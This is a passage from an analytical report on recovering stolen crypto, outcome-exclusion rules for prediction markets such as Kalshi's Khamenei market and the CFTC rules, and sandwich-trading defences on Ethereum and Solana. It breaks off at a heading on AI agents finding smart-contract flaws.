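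The bargain recovered more than half of the money, a larger share than the Arbitrum freeze did. But it also left the culprit with $47 million and showed other attackers that they might be able to negotiate to keep part of what they take. The bargain would probably not have worked with a group that had no interest in living openly afterwards.

Binance had the advantage of being a large company that could go to court within weeks. An Abu Dhabi court granted it a freezing order covering assets worldwide, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. American agencies and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026). By 1 December the total recovered or frozen was about $2.86 billion, and Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover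 in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi court had given those holding the assets six weeks to hand them over.

| Theft | Taken | Frozen or returned | Share | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mango Markets, 2022 | $114 million | $67 million | 59% | Bargain with the culprit |
| Cetus, 2025 | $223 million | $162 million | 73% | Validators blocked the addresses |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | $71 million | 24% | Security council moved the funds |
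| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion | $2.86 billion | 45% | Courts, agencies and companies |

These are some of the most successful recoveries in the industry, so the percentages are a poor guide to what victims of an ordinary theft can expect to recover. Bybit recovered only about 3% of its losses.

### When a clawback can work

Speed matters most, because stolen money becomes harder to reach with every transfer. One participant in the Arbitrum debate suggested that the system had worked well if the council responded within hours, but that the network should reconsider its monitoring or its voting threshold if the response took days. The council took more than two days, and it recovered a quarter of the money largely because the attackers had not moved that portion.

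The money also has to be somewhere that a person or group can freeze it. Arbitrum has a council, Sui has a fairly small set of validators, and the companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them. Nobody has a similar power over ordinary ETH on Ethereum or over bitcoin, so Sui's validators could not freeze the $60 million that had left Sui. Thieves therefore have a reason to leave any network with a council as fast as they can, and software that plans the transfers in advance could do that within minutes. But six months after the KelpDAO freeze, whoever robbed Binance still left $30 million on Arbitrum, so at least some thieves are slow to learn or find it hard to move such large sums.

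The power to freeze assets only helps if its holders are willing to use it, and legal risk may make them less willing. That is presumably why Binance offered to cover the council's costs. It would be cheaper to settle the rules in advance, and one delegate suggested doing so through a standing policy on assets the council freezes.

Such a policy would also have to specify who gets the money. Cetus and Binance were easier cases because one company could ask for the assets and promise to look after its own customers. With KelpDAO, the loss had spread from a bridge to a lending service, and the thief had creditors of its own. Services that build on one another often produce competing claims like these. A network could decide beforehand that recovered assets go first to the people who lost them in that theft, but an outside court would not have to agree.

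All of this is expensive, so it happens only when the sums are large. Nine people will not assemble at night to recover $10 for an AI agent, and no lawyer will go to court over x402 payments that average 26 cents. A thief could take $10 from each of a million agents, $10 million in total, without giving any single victim a reason to pursue it. A clawback would be very unlikely unless somebody added up the losses and acted for all the victims.

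## Outcome exclusion: contracts that may not pay on harm

An outcome-exclusion rule ensures that a listed harm never pays. With a clawback, someone must find the money after the harm has paid, and someone must be willing and able to take it. Judges and lawmakers applied outcome exclusion to wills and insurance long before anyone tried it on trading software.

In 1882 Elmer Palmer, a teenager in New York State, poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his estate and was thinking of changing the will. The will was valid, and no statute stopped a murderer from inheriting. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the state's highest court refused him the property anyway, on the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong.

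In eighteenth-century Britain, people could buy insurance policies on the lives of strangers, which amounted to betting on when they would die. The Life Assurance Act of 1774 made a policy void unless the buyer had an interest in the insured person's survival, as a creditor does, and limited the payout to the value of that interest. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later wrote that a policy without such an interest gives its holder a "sinister counter interest" in the insured person's death.

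The court in Palmer's case had to know who the killer was, but the insurance rule works without identifying a culprit because it applies to every buyer before anything has happened. That makes it the better model for an open economy, where culprits are often anonymous.

### Bets on war and assassination

A bet that somebody will be assassinated pays out much like a life insurance policy on a stranger. In 2010 Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures and prediction markets, the power to block such bets. The provision, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, covers contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is unlawful under federal or state law. The CFTC can add similar activities by rule.

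The statute lets the CFTC block a contract in one of these categories after finding it contrary to the public interest, but doesn't itself ban any. The agency's 2011 rule went further and banned all five categories without defining them, which, according to the law firm Cahill, caused a dispute nearly every time anyone tried to apply the rule.

A June 2026 proposal, CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), tried to draw the line more exactly. The test is whether a listed activity can settle the contract, not whether it affects the price. The proposal gives these examples, among others:

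| What the contract pays on | Does it involve a listed activity? |
|---|---|
| Russia hits Kyiv with a missile or drone | Yes, war |
| Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro is out of office, however it happens | Yes, assassination, because that is one way he could leave |
| Maduro leaves by electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, negotiated departure or natural death | No |
| Brent crude oil closes above $120 a barrel | No, even though wars move oil prices |

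The CFTC worried that a payout could encourage someone to commit the violence. It also feared that people planning an attack could buy "No" shares to make the attack look unlikely and draw attention elsewhere.

The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the rule contains no automatic ban, but the agency expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

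### Kalshi's market on Ali Khamenei

In January 2026, Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange, listed a market called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?". InGame points out that anyone reading only the title would expect it to pay "Yes" if Khamenei died. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February and killed him. Holders of "Yes" shares expected $1 per share.

*The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* quotes a clause in the contract that applied if Khamenei left office solely because he had died. Kalshi would then pay both sides according to the last traded price before the death. If Kalshi decided at its "sole discretion" that this price was unfair, a review committee would set another.

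The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* reports a settlement price of 39.5 cents a share. Someone with 10,000 "Yes" shares therefore received $3,950 instead of $10,000. The other $6,050 went to people who had bet on Khamenei staying, and who would have received nothing if he had resigned.

Published accounts differ on which trade Kalshi used to set the price. DL News reports that Kalshi used the last trade before official confirmation of Khamenei's death. According to *Kalshi refused to let traders profit from Khamenei's death*, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, promised to use the last trade before the first strike and to refund any position opened later.

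How much profit the rule removes depends on when the settlement price is taken. Once bombs are falling on a leader's compound, the price already reflects a fair chance that he is dead. Somebody who knew about the strike and bought at 20 cents the day before would nearly double their money at 39.5 cents, despite the exclusion. Using a price from before the strike would allow less profit, but that price will also have risen if people could see the attack coming. Cancelling the market and returning every stake would remove the profit on shares still held, but not on shares already sold.

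Many traders felt cheated. Kalshi had promoted the market heavily on social media for days (NPR, carried in Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader*, 2026). Customers filed a class action on 5 March. They argued that, with an American fleet nearby, death was the most likely way for a man of Khamenei's age to leave office, and that Kalshi knew it (Ward, *Kalshi sued over ouster of Iran leader prediction market*, 2026).

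Ward says the suit is over a failure to pay out $54 million, but NPR gives that figure as the amount traded. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* puts the amount traded at $21.7 million. It is therefore unclear how much the winners would have received without the clause.

Mansour replied that Kalshi designs its rules so that nobody profits from a death, and the company refunded its fees on the market. The clause had been in the terms all along, but an exclusion has to be well known to deter anyone. It can't have stopped traders who discovered it only after the death from hoping for that death or helping to cause it. On 2 March Kalshi filed a change that would put the settlement method in its general rulebook, which should help a little.

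Kalshi's clause is also broader than the CFTC's proposal would require, since it applies to natural deaths too. This makes sense because if a market pays on natural death, somebody has to establish the cause, and a poisoner has a reason to make a murder look like a heart attack. Under a rule that treats all deaths alike, the cause doesn't affect the payout. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, told NPR that the market should not have existed.

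### Threats to a journalist

The way a bet settles can also cause harm. Polymarket's bonded oracle relies on people who decide what happened by reading the news, so a bettor may make a lot of money depending on what a single article says.

In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, The Times of Israel's military correspondent, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near the town of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had been betting on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile did not count under the market's rules. Fabian wrote that strangers pressed him to change the story to say that only debris from an interception had fallen. When he refused, some threatened to kill him, and one complained that they stood to lose $900,000. Fabian went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts responsible.

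A bettor who threatens a reporter has no bond at stake and risks prison only if the police can find out who sent the messages.

An American exchange would have had trouble listing this bet, since a missile strike is an act of war. But Fabian was in danger because one identifiable person's account could decide who got the money, which could also happen with a bet on rainfall or a football match. In its June proposal, the CFTC objected to sports bets that settle only on a referee's decisions, partly because a few identifiable people make those decisions under pressure. Exchanges could apply the same reasoning to their sources, for example by requiring several independent reports before a bet settles. Somebody would then have to intimidate all of the reporters, which is harder but exposes more people to threats.

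### Hyperliquid and the JELLY token

Kalshi already had its clause when Khamenei died, but Hyperliquid, a derivatives exchange that runs on its own blockchain, had no rule for the trouble it faced on 26 March 2025. Its validators made one up that day.

JELLY was a small token, so thinly traded that modest buying could move its price a long way. One trader used several accounts to take about $4 million of positions that would gain if JELLY rose and about $4 million that would gain if it fell. When the price shot up, the losing side could not cover its losses. A vault funded by Hyperliquid's users took over that side, as it was designed to do with failed positions.

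The vault now had a $4 million short position in a token whose price somebody was pushing up. If the price quadruples, a short position of that size loses $12 million, and the vault's paper loss reached about that much. The trader's other accounts stood to gain roughly what the vault lost. This resembles what Avraham Eisenberg did to Mango Markets in 2022, except that Hyperliquid's validators intervened before the trader could collect.

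They voted to delist JELLY and to close every position at $0.0095, about the price at which the trader had started and far below the market price. This erased the trader's expected gain and turned the vault's $12 million loss into a profit of about $700,000. The analytics firm Arkham estimated that the trader had deposited $7.17 million and withdrawn $6.26 million, which left about $900,000 stuck on the exchange.

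The trader could therefore lose at most that $900,000 on the exchange. With a hoped-for gain of $12 million, and ignoring the cost of moving the price, a similar attempt would be worthwhile for anyone who thought it had more than about a 7% chance of success. Removing the gain deters people only if they expect to lose it nearly every time, and an improvised vote gives them little reason to expect that.

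Critics objected more to who had decided the manipulator's loss than to the loss itself. Gracy Chen, who ran the rival exchange Bitget, called Hyperliquid's conduct immature and unethical and compared the exchange to FTX, which collapsed in 2022 after misusing its customers' money. Arthur Hayes, a founder of the exchange BitMEX, said people should stop pretending that Hyperliquid was decentralised. The Hyper Foundation, which supports the exchange, controlled much of the stake behind the validators' votes. The vault was central to Hyperliquid's business, and the validators chose a price at which the vault made money.

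The defence of intervening is that the vault held ordinary users' savings, the market price was a product of manipulation, and waiting would have made the loss bigger. The validators' choice of price is harder to defend. If they only wanted to deny the manipulator a profit, they could have cancelled that trader's positions without leaving the vault better off than before. The $0.0095 price also wiped out the gains of honest traders who had bet on a rise. The foundation promised to compensate everyone except the holders of addresses it had flagged, so somebody had to decide who the culprits were, as the court did with Elmer Palmer.

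Hyperliquid then limited how much of the vault's money could back failed positions, tied the maximum size of bets on a token to the token's total market value, and moved delisting votes onto the blockchain, where anyone can see them. The size limits are probably the most useful change, because they reduce what a manipulator can gain and nobody has to judge the case afterwards. Public votes make favouritism easier to spot, but they don't change who votes.

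### Harms that nobody listed

Hyperliquid had to improvise because nobody had written a rule for its case. Any list of excluded harms will have gaps, and some are already visible in the CFTC's June proposal. Its warning about bets that a harmful act could settle mentions terrorism, war and assassination. Arson could settle a bet on whether a certain warehouse burns down, but the bet seems to fall outside that part of the test because its terms don't mention arson. American exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and this separate requirement may rule out the bet.

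The CFTC's review can also take longer than some of the bets. An exchange can certify that a new contract is lawful and open it for trading on the next business day. Under the December rule, a review must begin within ten days of the listing and can take 90 days. If the CFTC issues no order by then, the contract may stay listed. Khamenei died at most 58 days after Kalshi listed its market, so a full review would still have been running even if it had begun on the day of the listing.

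Some systems build the exclusion into software instead of relying on a reviewer, for example with rules that make it impossible to execute trades in a harmful order. This works only for harms that happen inside the system, so an exchange's software can't prevent an outside harm such as a missile strike.

### Other places to collect

If one exchange refuses to pay, people can bet somewhere else. While Kalshi was settling its market at a partial price, an account called "Magamyman" made more than $553,000 on Polymarket from bets on Iran and Khamenei placed just before his death. Polymarket ran those markets on an overseas exchange that American regulators do not supervise. NPR reports that most Americans who use it connect through software that hides who and where they are. Across Polymarket, people traded about half a billion dollars on when the United States would bomb Iran.

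Nobody has shown that Magamyman had inside information, and the White House denied that anyone around President Trump was involved. Even an insider could have known about the strike without causing it, and winning half a million dollars on a bet was not why Israel and the United States attacked Iran. A prediction market is more likely to be the deciding motive when the harm costs little and the culprit needs little help, as with sending a threatening message to a reporter.

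Regulators can sometimes penalize traders who move offshore. In April 2026 the CFTC charged an American service member with using confidential information about a military operation to bet on Maduro's fate, on a platform that was not registered with the agency. But that is an ordinary penalty, and it depends on finding the person. An exclusion works without catching anyone, though it loses this advantage as soon as one venue with enough money in it ignores the rule.

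Trading in related assets is an even bigger gap, because nobody proposes to close it. Somebody planning to attack a pipeline can buy oil futures, and the CFTC's own example treats a bet on the price of Brent crude as acceptable. The CFTC could hardly rule out such bets, since airlines and refineries use those markets to protect themselves against this kind of shock. It puts the notional value of the futures markets it regulates at around $31 trillion, compared with over $25 billion traded on registered prediction markets in 2025. Anyone able to carry out a large attack could make more money in futures, and attract less attention, than by betting on the attack itself.

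A partial exclusion may still be worth having. Oil prices depend on many things, so an attacker who trades oil takes more risk for each dollar of profit than one who can bet directly on the attack. For a killing, there is often no related asset to trade, because few people's deaths move a share price, but a prediction market can list a contract on anyone's death.

### What the prices are worth

The main argument for allowing such bets is that people can learn from the prices. A family in Tehran deciding whether to leave would like to know how likely an attack is, and so would a shipping company. Prediction markets have some record of accuracy. Ward notes that their prices were more accurate than the polls in the 2024 American election. The CFTC also accepts that event contracts in general produce useful information.

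It makes an exception for war and terrorism. The officials and soldiers who know most are not allowed to trade on their knowledge, so the price mainly reflects everyone else's guesses. If insiders trade anyway, the price becomes more accurate because they are leaking secrets. The target of an attack could also see an accurate price. If insiders' bets had made it obvious that a strike was coming, Khamenei could have moved.

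The economist Robin Hanson has defended these markets since 2003, when the Pentagon cancelled a planned exchange he had helped design for forecasts about the Middle East. Two senators had attacked it as betting on terrorism. Hanson argued that the planned stakes were too small to reward an attacker. He also argued that manipulators tend to make prices more accurate, because the money they are prepared to lose attracts better-informed traders. The second argument is weaker for war than for most subjects, since the law bars many of the best-informed people from trading.

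A compromise based on the first argument is to allow the bet but keep the sums too small to pay for the harm. On an open exchange, the limit would have to apply to the whole market rather than each account, much as Hyperliquid now caps the total bets on a token. A market capped at $10,000 would give people little reason to attack a city, but it would also give few people a reason to research whether someone will. Even that cap might be too high to deter threats against a reporter.

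## Trade-ordering rules: sandwich trading on Ethereum and Solana

An exclusion rule written into software can prevent harm only inside the system, and a sandwich trade happens entirely inside it. The bot profits by buying before its victim and selling after, so a rule that made this order impossible would make punishment unnecessary. Most remedies tried on Ethereum and Solana are weaker. They hide trades from the bots or expel validators that help them, and the blockchain records how the bots responded.

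### One sandwich trade in numbers

Sandwich trades are one form of MEV, the profit from choosing and ordering the transactions in a block. On 10 May 2025, an Ethereum user offered 0.83 ETH for a small token called RATO on the exchange Uniswap. Traders there buy from a pool of two tokens, and a formula sets the price from what is left in the pool, so each purchase makes the next one dearer. Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, give the figures:

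1. A bot bought 319.5 million RATO for 1.587 ETH, which pushed up the price.
2. The user's 0.83 ETH then bought 157.4 million RATO. Without the bot, it would have bought 167.1 million.
3. The bot sold its 319.5 million RATO for 1.642 ETH.

The user received 5.8% fewer tokens, a loss of about $115 at the price they would otherwise have paid. The bot made about $128 on its trades but kept $4.32 after paying $124 in costs, most of which was a fee to the builder of the block. Bots compete for the same victims, so the winner usually has to give up nearly all of its gain to get the position it wants in the block.

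Users can limit their losses by setting the worst price they will accept. *SoK*, a 2022 survey of defences against MEV, reports that a strict limit often makes trades fail after a small price change, while a loose limit lets a bot take more.

Stock markets deal with a similar problem through penalties. Mizrach and Yoshida note that in 2004 the major market-making firms on the New York Stock Exchange paid over $240 million in fines for trading ahead of their customers. Those firms were identifiable and licensed, whereas the owner of a sandwich bot on Ethereum is often anonymous. A sandwich trade also breaks no Ethereum protocol rule, so the protocol does not slash anyone's stake for it.

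Other kinds of MEV are less objectionable. If a token costs 2% more in one pool than in another, an arbitrage bot can buy in the cheap pool and sell in the expensive one until the prices roughly agree, which gives later traders a fairer price. Solana Compass' *Scale or Die at Accelerate 2025* describes arbitrage as benign and even necessary, along with liquidation, which closes loans whose collateral has lost too much value. An arbitrage bot can trade after the user, but a sandwich bot has to trade both before and after, so a rule can try to stop bots from trading ahead of the user while still letting them trade afterward.

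### How much the bots take

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) described bots on Ethereum that bid up their transaction fees to get ahead of one another. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021) then measured the earnings from sandwich trades, liquidations and arbitrage. They totaled $540.54 million over 32 months, as quoted in *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (2023). The 2021 paper also presented an algorithm that copied other people's waiting transactions without analyzing what they did, and estimated that it could have earned $35 million over the same period.

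In more recent data for Ethereum, bots made many attacks but little profit. Mizrach and Yoshida counted 124,946 sandwich trades in October 2024, using data from the analytics firm EigenPhi. The bots' net profit was $337,279, or about $2.70 per attack. They paid $7.9 million in fees on their closing trades, roughly 23 times their net profit.

Public dashboards can badly overstate the profits from sandwich attacks. In March 2026, EigenPhi listed $4.7 million of profit for the previous 30 days, but *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* traced 99% of it to three trades in tokens with almost no market. The dashboard reported a loss of $1.79 million for one user who had spent $1.44. Correcting these errors reduces the average profit per attack from about $76 to under $1, and the average loss per victim from $98 to $22. These averages imply about 62,000 attacks in the month, half as many as in October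 2024, and total victim losses of perhaps $1.4 million.

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough count of sandwich trades. It covers six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026 and focuses on victims whose trades a service or the network's design was supposed to protect.

| Network | Sandwich trades against protected users | Bots | Bots' profit after fees | Typical profit per attack before fees |
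|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345 million | $3.22 |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $643,000 | about $10 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $255,000 | about $10 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,400 | $0.16 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Monad | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The count includes only bots with at least 100 sandwich trades, most of them profitable, so it leaves out occasional attackers. The zeros may not last, because Monad had been running for less than a year, and the earliest attack that Heimbach and colleagues found on Solana came more than three years after Solana's launch.

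### Private routing

With private routing, users send trades directly to block builders instead of putting them in Ethereum's public queue, where any bot can read them. By March 2026, 85% of trades on decentralised exchanges and 95% of their volume used private routing, according to *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*.

Some people switch to private routing after being attacked. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) followed 36,205 addresses after their first sandwich in the public queue. Within 60 days, 37% had started to use private routing, and among those attacked seven times the share was 54%. Those who switched had lost about as much as those who didn't. Many victims traded again the same day, perhaps because they had not noticed the attack.

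On Ethereum, private routing seems to have greatly reduced extraction. Heimbach and colleagues found 1.79 million sandwich trades in the public queue over the three years, but the daily number fell sharply from late 2024 as users left the queue. The 30,607 attacks on private trades made up for only a small part of that drop. One operator appears to run all seven bots, and it works with poor information. A typical attack on a private trade had 58 other transactions between the bot's purchase and the victim's trade, whereas bots in the public queue usually trade right next to the victim. Mancino and Rezzoli had counted 2,932 private attacks in two months of 2024. Heimbach and colleagues found far fewer, partly because gaps in the earlier study's record of the public queue had made some public trades look private.

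Private trades can also become public by accident. Ethereum sometimes drops a block after its proposer has published it, which exposes the trades inside while they wait for another block. Bots attacked 2,875 of these trades. When a trade had also reappeared in the public queue, the bots paid 76% of their gross profit in fees, and the median attack earned one cent. When bots could find the trade only by examining the dropped block, they paid 11% in fees, and the median attack earned $37. More competition among bots therefore moved money to validators and builders, with no sign that it helped the victims.

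Rollups such as Base and Arbitrum have no public queue, because a single operator receives and orders the transactions. Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* that most patterns resembling sandwich trades on rollups in 2025 arose accidentally from other trading, with median profits close to zero.

Two episodes on Base show how hiding orders can fail to protect traders. In August 2023, a bot made 202 attacks during a documented leak of waiting transactions and stopped once engineers had fixed the leak. In early 2025, another bot found three wallets that bought a new token about every two minutes, for a similar amount each time. It traded around them more than 230 times, apparently without seeing any of their orders in advance. Any automated trader that trades this predictably would be exposed in the same way, however well it hides its orders.

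Tron has a public queue, but validators are supposed to process transactions in the order they arrive, so a bot can't simply pay to go first. Tron says this blocks about 98% of front-running. But the 12 bots that Heimbach and colleagues identified there succeeded in 74% to 96% of their attacks, probably by competing on speed instead of fees to get their purchases to the validator before the victim's trade.

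### Auctions that return part of the value

A large trade still creates arbitrage profits for bots that trade after it, even when it is routed privately. Order-flow auctions try to give some of that money to the user. The user sends a trade to the auction, which shows some or all of the trade's details to approved or anonymous bots. The bots bid for the right to trade immediately after the user, who receives part of the winning bid. The auction rejects any bid that would put a trade in front of the user's.

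The weakness is that a bot can learn about a trade in the auction and attack it by another route. Of the victims of attempted attacks on private Ethereum trades, 62.7% appeared in the records of at least one of four auctions. Some auctions hide part of each trade, but a bot that watches two of them may be able to combine what they reveal. Another auction, Blink, shows approved bots the full details and relies on them not to misuse the information. About 74% of the largest attacker's victims appeared in Blink's records. This doesn't prove that the information came from Blink, since many users send the same trade through several services.

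Users often had little to gain from showing their trades to bidders. Heimbach and colleagues examined 31,259 victims and found that for 62% of them no profitable arbitrage was possible, usually because the token had no second pool to trade against. A direct arbitrage would still have been profitable after transaction fees for only 1.5%. The auction had therefore exposed most of these users to attack with hardly any prospect of a rebate. They suggest withholding such trades from bidders, which would remove much of the risk at almost no cost.

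So these auctions return value on some trades and give attackers a new way to exploit others. Such attacks are few compared with those in the public queue, but they hit people who had chosen a service that promised protection.

### One price for everyone in the batch

A batch auction collects orders over a short period and settles them together, with every trade in a token at the same price. The bot that attacked the RATO buyer profited by buying at one price and selling at a higher one. If both of its trades had been in the same batch as the buyer's, they would have had the same price, and the bot would have lost what it paid in fees. The order of trades within a batch doesn't matter, so bots have no reason to pay for a particular position.

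The best-known example is CoW Protocol on Ethereum. Outside firms called solvers compete to propose the best settlement for each batch of trades, and the winner carries it out and earns a reward. *Hybrid Genetic Algorithm for Optimal User Order Routing* (2025) describes this as reversing the usual contest, because solvers compete to give users a better price.

The protection covers only the order of trades within a batch. Solvers still decide which orders to include. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of MEV across several systems, warns that solvers can wait until prices have moved and then take only the trades that favour them. *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (2025) cites research showing that two users' orders on CoW Protocol's exchange almost never match each other directly. Solvers must therefore fill most orders through ordinary pools, where the order of trades still matters, although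 a solver that has promised a price has good reason to protect the trade.

The remaining profit depends on how hard solvers compete. On CoW Protocol's exchange, the largest solver handled about 25% of the volume in early 2025, and the next five handled around 10% each. On a rival service, UniswapX, two firms handled over 90%. With so few bidders, a solver can keep more for itself without breaking any rule.

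CoW Protocol has kept adjusting its incentives. Since August 2025, it has rewarded solvers for quoting a price only if they later deliver a price at least as good, according to *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges* (2026). That December, it tied the maximum reward to the revenue from each settlement, which may favour large solvers. It also added a fee of about 0.02%, or about $2 on a $10,000 trade, compared with an average loss of $22 for a victim of a sandwich trade.

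Support for batch auctions comes mainly from this argument, because the large counts of sandwich trades don't measure batches separately. Batch auctions should eliminate extraction inside a batch, but some of the profit moves to the solvers.

### Solana closes a queue and drops validators

Solana was designed without a public queue. Users' software sends each transaction straight to the validators due to produce the next blocks. In November 2022, the infrastructure company Jito added its own queue, where bots could read transactions bound for participating validators while they were held for up to a fifth of a second.

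Sandwich trades peaked at about 125,000 a day just before Jito closed the queue in March 2024. Helius' *Solana MEV Report* says that Jito gave up significant revenue by closing it, and that harmful trading fell immediately. But less transparent private queues soon replaced Jito's.

The next remedy was to punish validators. Some organisations delegate large amounts of stake to validators, which lets them produce more blocks and earn more. The Solana Foundation removed validators linked to sandwich trading from its delegation programme in June 2024. The staking service Marinade did the same in February 2025, after a vote on the proposal described in *Marinade DAO Proposes Blocklisting 73 Validators to Combat Sandwich Attacks on Solana* (SolanaFloor, 2025). Jito's stake pool dropped more validators that October.

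Heimbach and colleagues break down their count by the periods between these measures. The last column gives the share of attacks that occurred in blocks from validators with at least 1.5 times as many attacks as expected from the number of blocks they produced.

| Period | Attacks per day | Bot's trades right next to the victim's | Attack spread over several blocks | In blocks of validators with unusually many attacks |
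|---|---|---|---|---|
| From July 2023, Jito's queue open | 9,000 | 54% | 39% | 50% |
| From March 2024, queue closed | 28,000 | 87% | 13% | 7% |
| From June 2024, after the Solana Foundation's removals | 46,000 | 84% | 15% | 16% |
| From February 2025, after Marinade's removals | 26,000 | 18% | 79% | 9% |
| From October 2025, after removals by Jito's pool | 20,000 | 1% | 96% | 2% |

The 9,000 average includes several quiet months, so it understates the peak. Even so, attacks were more frequent in the second half of 2024 than in the months after the queue closed. One researcher projected that a single sandwich operator would become Solana's largest staker within two years and proposed bringing back a public queue, according to Blockworks' *Solana should reintroduce a public mempool, researcher says*.

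Removing validators had a clearer effect on where attacks happened than on how many there were. Bots stopped relying on particular validators and began to buy in one block and sell in another, which gives them less control because other people can trade in between. The number of attacks fell by more than half from the late-2024 level, and an economist at the Solana developer Anza described the rate as "way down" in Blockworks' *Solana sandwich attacks ‘way down’*. The removals may not be the only cause. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* points to a decline in memecoin trading after a scandal in February 2025. Memecoins are small joke tokens that sandwich bots often target.

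As with other bans, operators could also evade the removals. According to a later proposal on Marinade's forum, *Proposal : Introduction of a New Penalty Mechanism for Sandwich Attackers*, banned operators started new validators under new identities. Marinade has since added a penalty. Under its *Blacklist Policy*, a blacklisted validator loses its delegated stake without warning and pays a one-time charge from its bond. This adds a cost to each new identity, but it only deters operators who earn less from sandwich trades than the charge and the lost stake are worth.

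By 2025, the victims were concentrated among users of a few trading apps. Users of one app, Axiom, made up 41% of victims in the second quarter, at least 13 times their share of trading. Counting only attacks with a single possible victim roughly halves the gap, but it remains large. Nobody has shown that Axiom leaks its users' trades. Axiom users may trade more of the thinly traded tokens that suit sandwich bots.

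Many of these users thought they were protected. Since Jito introduced a setting that forbids front-running, Axiom has used it on 98.5% of the trades in which its users were attacked. But the setting applies only to trades bundled through Jito, and most of the attacks show no sign of having used Jito's bundles. Gerzon, Weintraub and colleagues (2025) found over 500,000 sandwich trades on Jito, with losses of more than $7.7 million. They also found that many users took defensive measures even though such attacks were fairly rare overall.

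### The capacity that search bots use up

Competition over MEV produces sandwich bots and also uses up blockchain capacity. Flashbots found in 2025 that bots searching for arbitrage used more than half of the computing capacity on several rollups while paying less than 10% of the fees. It also put their share of Solana's block space at 40%. On Base, capacity grew by almost three-quarters between November 2024 and February 2025, and the bots took nearly all of the increase.

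Hiding waiting trades protects users, but it is also one cause of spam transactions. When bots can't see these trades, they can't tell when an arbitrage opportunity is about to appear, so they send transactions that check prices and do nothing if there is no profit. Flashbots describes a bot that made 12 cents from one arbitrage, paid 2 cents in fees on it, and sent about 350 failed attempts for each success. Those attempts used roughly 650 times as much capacity as the arbitrage needed.

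Other measurements also show bots using a lot of capacity, but the amounts differ. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) attributes 51% of capacity on Base, 55% on Optimism and only 7% on Arbitrum in early 2025 to this kind of arbitrage. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure*, which covers all of 2025, puts the figure at about a quarter on both Base and Arbitrum.

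*Timing Games*, a mathematical model of this competition, suggests why technical improvements don't solve the problem. If an opportunity is worth V and each attempt costs c, the total number of attempts with two or more competitors is approximately

V ÷ c.

Bots competing for an opportunity worth $1 make about 100 attempts if each costs one cent, or 1,000 if each costs a tenth of a cent. Cheaper transactions therefore lead to more failed attempts, and the bots together still spend about as much as the opportunity is worth.

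An auction that shares arbitrage profits with users doesn't restore this capacity. Every computer that keeps a full copy of the blockchain still has to process the failed arbitrage attempts, and ordinary users pay higher fees. Flashbots lists tiny payments by AI agents among the uses that these fees price out.

Flashbots proposes letting bots read waiting trades inside sealed hardware, which would allow them to trade after a user but not before. Bots would bid openly for the position after the user's trade. This should reduce their need to attempt trades blindly. Flashbots builds such auctions, so it has an interest in the proposal, and users would have to trust the hardware to keep their trades secret.

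### How quickly the bots adapted

The operator behind the seven Ethereum bots usually replaced one with the next within a week. It also seems to have changed its targets as users changed which auctions they chose, although the Blink records may exaggerate this change because they begin only in August 2025. On Solana, attacks averaged 28,000 a day in the three months after the queue closed. At about the time it closed, bots began to split their trades between accounts, probably to avoid detection. They took longer to move from attacks inside one block to attacks across several, but nearly all had done so by the end of 2025.

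Bots could adapt to these measures because buying before the victim was still possible and profitable. Private routing made victims harder to see, Tron's rule made bots race to buy first, and the removals on Solana took away validators that helped the bots. Each measure made attacks more expensive or more likely to fail, which was enough to stop most of them on Ethereum. On Solana, thousands of bots still found the attacks profitable enough to continue.

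When every trade in a batch gets the same price, no bot can buy ahead of somebody else in that batch at a lower price, even with faster software, more accounts or a cooperative validator. A bot could still guess which trades were coming, buy in an earlier batch and sell in a later one, but it would risk the price moving against it in between.

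## What AI agents change about the cost of an exploit

Batch auctions run on smart contracts, and a flaw in one could let somebody take the money without trading. Finding such a flaw used to take a skilled person's time. AI agents can now do some of the searching for a few dollars per contract.

### Tests on contracts with known flaws

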